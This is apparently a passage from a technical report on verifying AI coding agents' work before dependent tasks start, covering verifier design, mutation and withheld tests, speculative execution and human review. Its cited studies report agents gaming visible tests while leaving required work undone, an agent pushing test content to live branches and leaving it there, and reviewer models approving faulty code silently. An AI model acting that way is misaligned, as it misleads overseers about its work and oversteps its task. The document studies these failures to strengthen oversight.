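The builder's final program was correct every time, so the study can show how often a verifier would block correct work, but not how often it would stop faulty work. Sion and April calculated that if every test had to pass, the two-phase verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. Very few of its tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a correct program. If 0.7% of tests are wrong independently of one another, a suite of 100 has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test.

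That count of eight excludes errors caused by a defect in the researchers' test program, which recorded tests with parameters as failures because it could not run them. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that at first seemed wrong. A builder agent exposed it by rejecting the complaints and explaining why. Agent A should likewise be able to dispute a test, and someone else should settle the dispute by checking the specification.

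### Whether the verifier should be a different model

Using a model from another company did not help in Sion and April's study. There were 13 faults that the Claude verifier found more often than GPT-5.5 did, and none that GPT-5.5 found more often. The study tested only one model from each company, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at the job. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its reviewers differ in capability as well as in independence.

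Different models are likely to share some mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 48 programs that agents wrote from one specification. If the programs had failed independently, there would probably have been about 115 cases of simultaneous failure, but there were 429. The similarity persisted across agents and programming languages, and many of the faults came from a few weak points in the specification. Changing models can't remove that cause, because the new model would work from the same specification. Taking a majority vote among the programs still reduced failures significantly.

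*Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment in which two copies of one model worked in sequence. On 90% of the missions where either failed, both did. Changing the model reduced this overlap, but changing only the vendor did not. Neither copy checked the work, so this is only indirect evidence about verifiers.

A fresh context and a clear specification are therefore the better-supported precautions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains that a reviewer needs a specification because, without one, it can only compare the code with itself. In the shop, such a reviewer might accept a payment function that takes dollars because it is consistent with the rest of the code, without being able to tell whether dollars are the right unit.

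### Reviews that lead to repairs

A check can also help agent A improve its work before anyone decides whether to release tasks B and C. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks, using seven coding models and roughly 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The table shows how much the share of tasks solved changed with each group of designs, averaged over the models.

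| Added check | Terminal-Bench (points) | SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times if the gate rejects completion |
| Review by a separate agent | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

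Reminding agents to check their work is easy and mildly useful. Without reminders, agents rarely ran a recognizable check between edits. When reminded, they usually ran some check, though not always the right one. For example, one agent confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked forbidden changes to its wording.

Unlike a gate that holds back dependent tasks, the completion gates in this study keep the same agent working. When the agent tries to finish, the harness prompts it to check its work or rejects the attempt. This sometimes exposed a real fault, but it also gave the agent a chance to break something. In one run, an agent rechecked a deployment by pushing test content to the live branches, left the content there and failed the task.

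A cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, did the separate reviews, starting in a fresh context with the task and the agent's changes. It could run its own checks but not edit the work. In one task, an agent translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, and the agent's own tests passed. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original format had no room for. The agent corrected the formatting and passed. Also giving the reviewer the agent's full work history helped on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on SWE-bench Verified, and it made the review cost 29% to 43% more.

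More reviewing brought smaller gains. In one design, a single review gave 62.7% accuracy on Terminal-Bench, two rounds gave 65.6% and four gave 66.1%.

These scores measure the work after repair, not how often the reviewer approved faulty work or objected to correct work. Even with the best review design, agents failed 35.4% of the Terminal-Bench attempts, so a completed review isn't enough reason to start tasks B and C. The reviewer was always a different model from the coding agent, so the study also can't separate the benefit of a fresh context from that of a second model.

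### Tests that copy the code's mistakes

A verifier that reads the code before writing tests may base them on what the code does instead of what it should do. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a requirement and a program that was supposed to meet it, and asked for checks based on the requirement. Good checks had to reject a version that broke the requirement and accept every version that met it, including those written differently. None of the four agents did this on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. They missed the violation on 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected a valid program on 15% to 27%.

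Zhong and colleagues then repeated 100 of the tasks but showed the agents the faulty program. The agents' success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 had detected the violation on 66% of these tasks when it saw the correct program, but on only 33% when it saw the faulty one. When its checks rejected that program, it usually concluded that the checks were wrong. This result strongly supports the order that Sion and April used, in which the verifier writes its first tests from the specification alone and can't revise them after reading the code.

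Tests that cover every requirement can still pass incorrect code if their expected results are wrong. In *FeatureArc*, the agents' self-tests addressed every acceptance criterion in 68.4% of stages, yet only 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests for new behavior. The researchers examined 60 failures in which the agent's own tests had covered every criterion and passed. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the result that the agent got wrong.

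### Testing the tests

Before relying on a verifier, the orchestrator can test it on work known to be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. An agent writes a verifier for a task before anyone has attempted it, and the system runs the verifier on a wrong result, such as the starting files with no work done. If the verifier crashes or accepts the result, the agent gets one chance to write another.

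One task was to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate. The starting file always returned the center of the plate. A verifier from another system checked only that the answer was a valid point, so it accepted the untouched file. The verifier from Veritas simulated damage at three known points and rejected the file.

If the replacement verifier also fails the trial, Veritas delivers the original verifier. This is reasonable in an experiment that scores verifiers, but a gate should stay closed until it has a verifier that passes the trial.

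Veritas also tells the agent to trust the database over a worker's statements when both bear on a requirement. A worker can write that it has canceled a booking without doing so, but the database shows whether the booking was canceled. In the shop, the amount recorded by the bank's test server should likewise outweigh anything agent A writes about it.

On all four benchmarks with executable checks, verifiers from Veritas agreed with the official verdicts more closely than those from seven other systems using the same underlying model. They were still far too strict to use as gates by themselves. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, they rejected 97% of the untouched starting states but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official tests tend to be too lenient. On 36 of 106 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, a correct solution still passed the official tests in full after Zhang, Bai and colleagues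 removed one block of its changes.

Rejecting untouched files is an easy trial for the tests, and mutation testing is a harder one. A program makes one small change to the code, creating a "mutant", and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. For task A, one mutant could multiply the amount by 100 instead of dividing it, and another could skip the check for repeated requests. A mutant that passes all five required tests points to a missing test, unless the change doesn't affect what the code does.

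Agents write tests that catch surprisingly few mutants. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, asked six models to write complete test suites for 165 programs from detailed specifications. These were the results for the best two:

| Model | Tests that accept the correct program | Mutants caught | Reference tests passed by the model's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
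| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |

The models could write most of a program correctly, but their tests caught barely half of the faults at best. The suites often tested a main feature but left out combinations of inputs. For example, one command had to accept several files, and the mutant ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests used only one file, so they passed. Pooling the tests from three companies' models raised the share of mutants caught only from 54% to 59%, which is further evidence that different models' tests miss the same faults.

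Each mutant broke a single requirement in a narrow way, so real faults may be easier to catch. Agents also did better when testing smaller changes. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), agents' tests for repairs in SWE-bench Verified caught 68.1% of mutants, compared with 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. About 5% of all the mutants were caught only by the agents' tests, so those tests are worth keeping alongside the required ones.

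A developer can use the mutants that tests miss to decide what to add to the required-test list. *LoLBench* (2026) describes a benchmark whose original tests caught 1,031 of 1,688 mutants (61%). After agents wrote more tests, aimed mainly at the missed mutants, the total rose to 1,620 (96%). Because the new tests targeted these mutants, 96% probably overstates the share of new faults the tests would catch.

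### What withheld tests add

An agent that can see every required test may stop once those tests pass, even if the specification asks for more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features. Withheld tests combined those features, as the specification required. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the withheld ones, especially in larger programs. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and withheld results, but none eliminated them. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that agents with access to the tests could pass them while leaving the requested software library unused or missing.

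Smaller tasks show the same weakness. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests in *SWE-Gate* (2026), 221 (34.3%) failed separate tests of other constraints on the change. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed the hidden ones. Letting an agent keep revising its work doesn't help if all the visible tests pass, because the agent gets no feedback on what to change.

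Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between results on visible and hidden tests as a measure of gaming. This is probably too harsh, because combining features is harder than implementing each one, so an honest but incomplete program would also show a gap. *OWE-Bench* (2026) recommends comparing the agents' gap with that of a known good design on the same tests. In one of its tasks, the agents' gap was larger than the design's, but about half of the excess was linked to the larger buildings in the hidden set. Whether the agent gamed the tests or left the work incomplete matters little to an orchestrator deciding whether to start task B, because the payment function is faulty in either case.

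Withholding every test would also be a mistake, because agents use tests to learn what they must preserve. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, showing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 the tests for earlier requests improved their results by 4 to 5 percentage points. The shop could show agent A the charge test and the older payment tests, and withhold a few tests that combine charges, repeated requests and refunds.

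When a withheld test fails, agent A still needs enough information to fix the code. In Sion and April's design, the builder learns the input, what the program did and which requirement it broke, but doesn't see the test code. Each message reveals part of the test, so after several rounds, passing the withheld tests is weaker evidence that the code handles untested cases, and the developers should add new tests.

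A withheld test is fair only if the specification states what it requires. In a pilot on 20 short programming problems, Sion and April's builder failed the withheld tests once, because they required a particular result for a negative input that the specification had not mentioned. A gate with such a test would block correct work, and agent A could not tell why.

Some withheld tests should cover the whole product. In *FeatureArc*, 273 runs passed the tests for their final stage, but 69 of them (25.3%) then failed the tests for the complete feature. In the shop, such a test could make a purchase and then refund it.

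### What a person still has to decide

Tests based on the specification can't expose mistakes that lie outside the code. Sion and April describe four gaps between what people want and what happens in production. The examples below are from the shop.

| Gap | Between | Example | What can address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the shop needs and the specification | The specification requires cents, but the shop also sells in yen, which has none | A person who knows the business |
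| Conformance | The specification and the program | The function still takes dollars | Tests, reviews and proofs |
| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | No visible test sends the same request twice | Withheld tests |
| Model | Assumptions about the environment and production | The real bank handles repeated requests differently from its test server | Evidence from actual use |

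Let $R$ be what the shop needs, $S$ the specification, $W$ the assumptions about the environment and $P$ the program. The payment function does its job if

$$P \models S \qquad \text{and} \qquad S \land W \models R$$

A passing verdict is evidence only that the program meets its specification. A program can meet its specification perfectly and still fail customers because the specification or the assumptions behind it are wrong.

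A person can judge the second condition better than an agent that has seen only the specification. METR found that maintainers would decline about half of the repairs that passed the tests, which suggests that people notice problems the tests don't cover. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection of code, but concedes that people usually say when they are uncertain, while a model may silently approve the code. It recommends requiring several independent agents to agree and training reviewers to answer "I don't know". Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents share blind spots, and neither remedy gives them facts missing from the specification, such as that the shop sells in yen.

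People can't read everything that agents write, so Sion and April propose that they review a shorter document called a Verification Contract. Before coding starts, it lists what the builder's work must demonstrate, the evidence required for each point and any open questions. A person approves the contract and, before release, sees a report of what the verifier confirmed, refuted and could not test. The study did not test this document with people or measure whether it improves their decisions.

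A verifier working from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, such as whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The shop's developers could answer that question before agent A starts. But they may not learn about a difference between the real bank and its test server until after release. Sion and April would then add it to the contract as a new requirement or an open question.

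## When to wait for the verdict and when to proceed without it

While the verifier tests task A, agents B and C sit idle. A two-minute wait hardly matters, but waits add up along a chain of tasks. Some teams have concluded that strict gates do more harm than the errors they prevent.

### Cursor's browser project

The best-known case against strict gates comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin describes how hundreds of agents built a web browser called FastRender. At first, every commit had to be fully correct. A single typo or changed function could halt the system, because many agents left their own tasks to repair the same error and got in each other's way. All work also had to pass through an "integrator" that controlled quality, which became a bottleneck.

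Lin removed both requirements. The system then peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, with an error rate he calls "small and constant". He proposes a final "green" branch, for which an agent would regularly snapshot the code and repair it before release. In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, he said the errors were small, such as a syntax error or a changed interface, and agents repaired them within a few commits. He gives no figure for the error rate, and commits per hour don't measure how much work was finished.

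In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried to compile each of the project's last 100 commits, and every one failed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lin, because code can have a low, steady error rate and still almost never compile. If 2% of 1,000 hourly commits introduce an error and each error lasts 15 minutes, an average of five errors are present at any time. If they occur independently, the chance of finding none is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.

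The 100 commits are also a narrow sample. At the peak rate, they would cover six minutes of work, so one unrepaired error could have broken them all. They show that the browser didn't compile around the time Cursor announced it, but it may have compiled earlier. A later commit passed the compiler's check, although the blogger suspected from the commit history that a person had made the final repairs. Lin then showed Willison the browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly.

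Critics have also said that 88% of builds failed. That figure is unconfirmed, and failed CI runs are weak evidence about the code anyway. In another Cursor project, a spreadsheet program, only 247 of 160,469 runs succeeded. A commenter in a discussion started by embedding-shape said the others failed because the project had exceeded its spending limit.

Cursor's experience is a good argument against making every agent wait for a perfect codebase, but the release rule for task A holds back only the tasks that depend on A. FastRender's errors were also easy to notice, because code that doesn't compile interferes with every agent's work. But a payment function that still takes dollars compiles, so agents might build on it for days.

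Merging can also be strict when many agents work in parallel. VirtusLab's *Your CI Lies Too* describes an approach in which agents may waste some effort by duplicating each other's work or conflicting, but only changes that pass CI reach main.

### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of undoing

Let $p$ be the chance that task A is right, $R$ the cost of undoing what agents build on it if it is wrong, and $W$ the cost of waiting for the verdict. A simple rule is to proceed early when

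$$(1-p)\,R < W$$

Suppose $p$, the probability that the work passes, is 0.9 and waiting for the verdict takes 10 minutes. If undoing the later work would take 60 minutes, the expected loss from an early start is 6 minutes, so the orchestrator should proceed. If undoing it would take 300 minutes, the expected loss is 30 minutes, and the orchestrator should wait.

The rule slightly overstates the benefit of starting early, because an early start saves time only when task A is right. If A is wrong, agent B has to wait for the repair anyway. The expected saving is therefore $pW$ instead of $W$. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) uses this stricter form and converts both sides to dollars. Its method is for tasks that start from a guess at the earlier task's output, but the arithmetic also applies when the output exists and only the verdict is missing. The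 table shows the highest $R$ at which an early start is worthwhile if waiting for the verdict takes 10 minutes.

| Chance that task A is right | Simple rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 99% | 1,000 minutes | 990 minutes |

The two forms differ most when A is likely to be wrong. In Luo and colleagues' study, work that passed a self-check was about as likely to be wrong as right. On tasks that hard, starting the later work early is rarely worthwhile unless it is very easy to undo.

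Fareed also lets the operator demand a larger margin. At the most cautious setting, the expected net gain must be at least as large as the full loss from a failed early start. With $p$ at 0.9, $W$ at 10 and $R$ at 60, the expected net gain is only 3 minutes, so agent B would wait at that setting. His tests use synthetic numbers, so they confirm the arithmetic but not how well a team can estimate $p$.

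$W$ depends on the project's schedule and the quality of its tests. If agent B's work isn't on the critical path, a delay does almost no harm. If the tests fail for reasons unrelated to the change, the wait can be much longer than one test run. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, describes an evening when brittle tests used up $180 of CI time. About $60 of that went to failed and canceled runs, but many of the successful runs were needed only because earlier ones had failed. Agents also used about two million tokens investigating the failures. Removing the gate would have saved that money, but so would repairing the tests.

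In one OpenAI project, waiting for checks takes far more time than correcting mistakes later. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team that began with three engineers built a product of about a million lines in five months, with agents writing all the code. Few checks block a merge, and agents often rerun inconsistent tests instead of letting them stop the work. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible for a team producing changes slowly. Corrections still took time, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave much of that work to agents as well.

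Requiring passing tests for every merge into main can also prevent anyone from merging a fix for broken tests. Agent Zone, a guide to running agents, therefore recommends alerting someone when CI is failing but still allowing merges. It counts a task as completed only after the merged commit has passed CI. An orchestrator can likewise let a repair into main while keeping the dependent tasks blocked.

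### Steps that nobody can undo

Suppose task C included running the refund job on real accounts, and a wrong payout would cost the shop as much as 50,000 minutes of work. Starting C before the verdict on task A to save 10 minutes would be justified only if the chance $p$ that A is right exceeded 99.98%. Nobody can estimate $p$ that precisely without a record of many thousands of similar tasks.

Fareed therefore rules out such steps before applying any formula. An early start is allowed only if the step has no outside effects, if repeating it correctly overwrites the wrong result, or if the system can hold back its effects until the check is complete. In the shop, this could mean:

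| Step | Before the verdict on task A |
|---|---|
| Agent C writes the refund job on its own branch | Allowed, because the orchestrator can discard the branch |
| Agent B writes a test order under a fixed ID | Allowed, because a rerun overwrites it |
| The refund job prepares emails to customers | Allowed if the emails stay in a queue |
| The refund job pays a customer | Not allowed |

Agent C can therefore write the refund job early, as long as nobody runs it on real accounts. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent's individual actions. A weaker model works ahead and can read whatever it needs, but the system holds that model's first action that would change anything until a stronger model has reviewed the work.

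### Starting dependent tasks provisionally

Between waiting and proceeding freely, the orchestrator can let agents B and C start on condition that it may later throw their work away. For agent B, a provisional start would work like this:

1. The orchestrator gives agent B a separate branch that starts from task A's build and records that build's fingerprint as an assumption.
2. Agent B works on the branch but can't merge it or take any step that nobody can undo. Tasks that depend on B stay blocked.
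3. If a pass arrives for that fingerprint, the assumption holds, and agent B's work can go on to its own check.
4. If the verdict is a fail, or agent A hands over a different build, the orchestrator stops agent B and restarts it from a build that has passed or is awaiting its own verdict.

In the earlier timeline, agents B and C would have lost four minutes each by starting on build 03bc, which failed. Starting on the repaired build at 14:31, instead of waiting for its pass at 14:52, would have saved 21 minutes. The orchestrator could have predicted that starting on a bad build would waste little time, even though it could not have predicted which build would pass.

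Provisional starts are cheap because they limit $R$. If $n$ agents start early, they can waste at most $nW$ minutes before the verdict, plus whatever it takes to clean up. If discarding a branch is free and a minute of an agent's work costs as much as a minute of delay, the stricter rule becomes

$$(1-p)\,nW < pW, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When task A has a 90% chance of being right, it is worth starting as many as eight agents on dependent steps before the verdict. At 52%, it is worth starting only one. The length of the test run doesn't change these limits, although during a long run agents may produce work that is harder to discard.

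*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts later steps while a verifier is still checking an earlier one, but only as many as can finish before the verdict is due. Compared with waiting for each verdict, this reduced the average time to a verified result by 48.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, 30.6% on mathematics and 21.9% on instruction-following tasks. These workflows used small models and short steps, and the verifiers were language models that could also correct the output. The savings could be quite different where agents spend hours editing a shared project.

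Ro and colleagues also tried to avoid discarding work unnecessarily, since later steps could be kept if the verifier changed only the wording of an answer. A simple similarity measure recognized such cases fairly well in ordinary text. For code and mathematics, none of their measures did better than chance, so the system discards everything that followed the changed answer. This approach makes sense for the payment function, where deleting a single division changes every charge by a factor of 100. Starting again from a clean branch also keeps agent B from preserving a workaround for the old fault.

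#### SubmitQueue at Uber

Uber has long used provisional results to merge human programmers' changes. In *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019) describe Uber's system, SubmitQueue, which guarantees that every commit on the main branch has passed all its build steps. One reason they give for this guarantee is that when main is broken, developers may build on code that someone later rolls back.

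SubmitQueue tests a change before the changes ahead of it have passed or failed. It can prepare for their failure as well as their success, whereas some merge queues prepare only for success. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how SubmitQueue chooses what to build. Suppose the cache change from the earlier price service example is first in the queue, the bulk update is second, and the cache change has a 90% chance of passing.

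| Build | Chance that SubmitQueue needs the result |
|---|---|
| Main and the cache change | 100% |
| Main, the cache change and the bulk update | 90% |
| Main and the bulk update | 10% |

The number of possible builds roughly doubles with each conflicting change, so ten changes have 1,023 possible builds. SubmitQueue predicts which results it will need and runs those builds first. An earlier version stopped an estimated 40% to 65% of builds early because newly arrived changes seemed more promising. After Juloori and colleagues added a minimum probability for starting a build and predictions of how long each build will take, CI use fell by about 53% and the 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 37%.

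Uber's merge queue, SubmitQueue, can let a small code change overtake a large one. If the small change gets the same test result with and without the large one, SubmitQueue can decide on it without waiting for the large one's tests. *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* reports that this improved waiting times by 74%.

SubmitQueue is strong evidence that speculative testing can work at scale without letting untested code into main, but it is weaker evidence for starting task B early. Uber's programmers had already written their changes, so a wrong prediction wasted only computer time. If task A is wrong, agent B may have to rewrite its code.

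#### Provisional work by single agents

Recent agent systems run single actions speculatively. *AOSpec* (2026) guesses an agent's next action and runs it in an isolated copy of the environment, recording the environment's version. It uses the result only if the agent then requests exactly that action and the version still matches. The version check works the same way as comparing build fingerprints before accepting agent B's provisional work.

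*TomasuLLM* (2026) tests whether running actions ahead of time makes a coding agent's work worse. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three runs each, the agent solved 41.7% (±4.3 percentage points) both with and without it. A separate audit of 4,010 reused results found none that the system should have rejected. This is encouraging evidence that the system can track which results are safe to reuse, but a wrong guess about a single command wastes far less work than an hour spent building on a faulty payment function.

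### Quick checks first, full suites later

A pipeline can also shorten the wait by splitting the tests. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a company with three months' worth of regression tests, too many to run before each commit. Engineers instead ran a selection that took about ten minutes on the fastest machines they could buy. The company ran the larger set separately, and one or two engineers sorted its new failures into real faults and false alarms.

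*Shifting Left of CI* (2026) recommends that coding agents run fast checks on their own machines before pushing, while the CI service remains the final gate. It compares this to a web form that checks an entry in the browser to save time, then checks it again on the server because the browser check can't be relied on.

A quick check makes an early start safer by raising $p$. Suppose task A has a 90% chance of being right and the full suite takes 60 minutes. By the stricter rule, an early start pays off if undoing the later work would cost less than 540 minutes. Now add a two-minute check that catches 60% of faults and never rejects correct work. After a pass, the chance that A is right is

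$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4} \approx 0.957$$

With 58 minutes still to wait, the limit rises to about 1,305 minutes. The benefit depends on which faults the quick check catches. For task A, the quick check should include the charge test, because agents B and C both rely on the function taking cents. A check of formatting and spelling might run faster, but it would hardly change the chance that B's and C's work is usable.

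The orchestrator can start tasks B and C provisionally after the quick check and wait for the full suite before merging their work. Task D still waits for the full suite on the merged build.

This arrangement doesn't remove the pressure on CI. In *AI versus Throughput*, Nygard (2026) points out that the time from commit to production has grown as teams have added automated checks, and that agents' errors call for even more checks. He suggests having agents catch more of the faults between services in their local builds, before the changes reach the shared pipeline.

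### When changes outrun reviewers

More automated checks may also weaken human review. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, when agents produce changes that need approval much faster than a person can understand them, reviewers still have the authority to approve changes, but they approve whatever has passed CI.

In their view, adding checks makes this worse. Reading a green check mark takes much less time than reading code, so busy reviewers look at the check marks instead. As this becomes normal, they grow less familiar with the code and can understand fewer changes. If something later goes wrong, the reviewer cites the CI result, and nobody who approved the change can explain why it seemed safe.

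Projects where agents produce changes faster than people can review them are easy to find. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) notes that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February. But a backlog also shows that reviewers can leave changes waiting instead of approving them unread. Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion also requires that a person sign off each change, that no one be responsible for a whole batch, and that the organization value speed over careful review. Lopopolo's team doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because people there can review pull requests but don't have to.

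The claim that checks themselves weaken review is less certain. Romanchuk and Bondar did not test it, and they assume that checks leave the reviewer's workload unchanged. The effect depends on what the team does with the time that checks save. Suppose agents produce 100 changes a day and a reviewer can understand 20. If new checks reject 30 faulty changes before the reviewer sees them, the share that gets a proper review rises from 20% to 29%. If the team responds to the checks by running twice as many agents, 140 changes a day get through and the share falls to 14%.

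Reviewers also don't have to divide their time equally. They can study a change to a payment function and skip spelling corrections. Still, if they rely on CI alone, they will probably miss the kinds of problems that METR's maintainers found in fixes that had passed the tests.

The best reply is to have people approve the criteria instead of each change, as Sion and April propose with their Verification Contract. On Lopopolo's team, people set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, likewise argues for directing human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it. A person in the shop could approve the five required tests for task A once, and those tests would then apply to every later change to the payment function, no matter how many agents worked on it.

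This is close to one of Romanchuk and Bondar's proposals, which is to make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system. Their other proposals are to limit the agents' output to what people can review, or to let the system deploy by itself and hold the organization liable. They limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. It therefore applies to the release in task D, but gives no reason to have a person approve the provisional start of task B.

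Approving criteria works only if people can keep up with the criteria and find out what the criteria miss. Reading a random sample of changes would help them find those gaps. If five of the day's 100 changes have a fault that the existing tests can't detect, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has about a 68% chance of drawing at least one of the five. Over five such days, the chance is more than 99%. The reviewer may still overlook the fault, but a new required test can be added for each one found.
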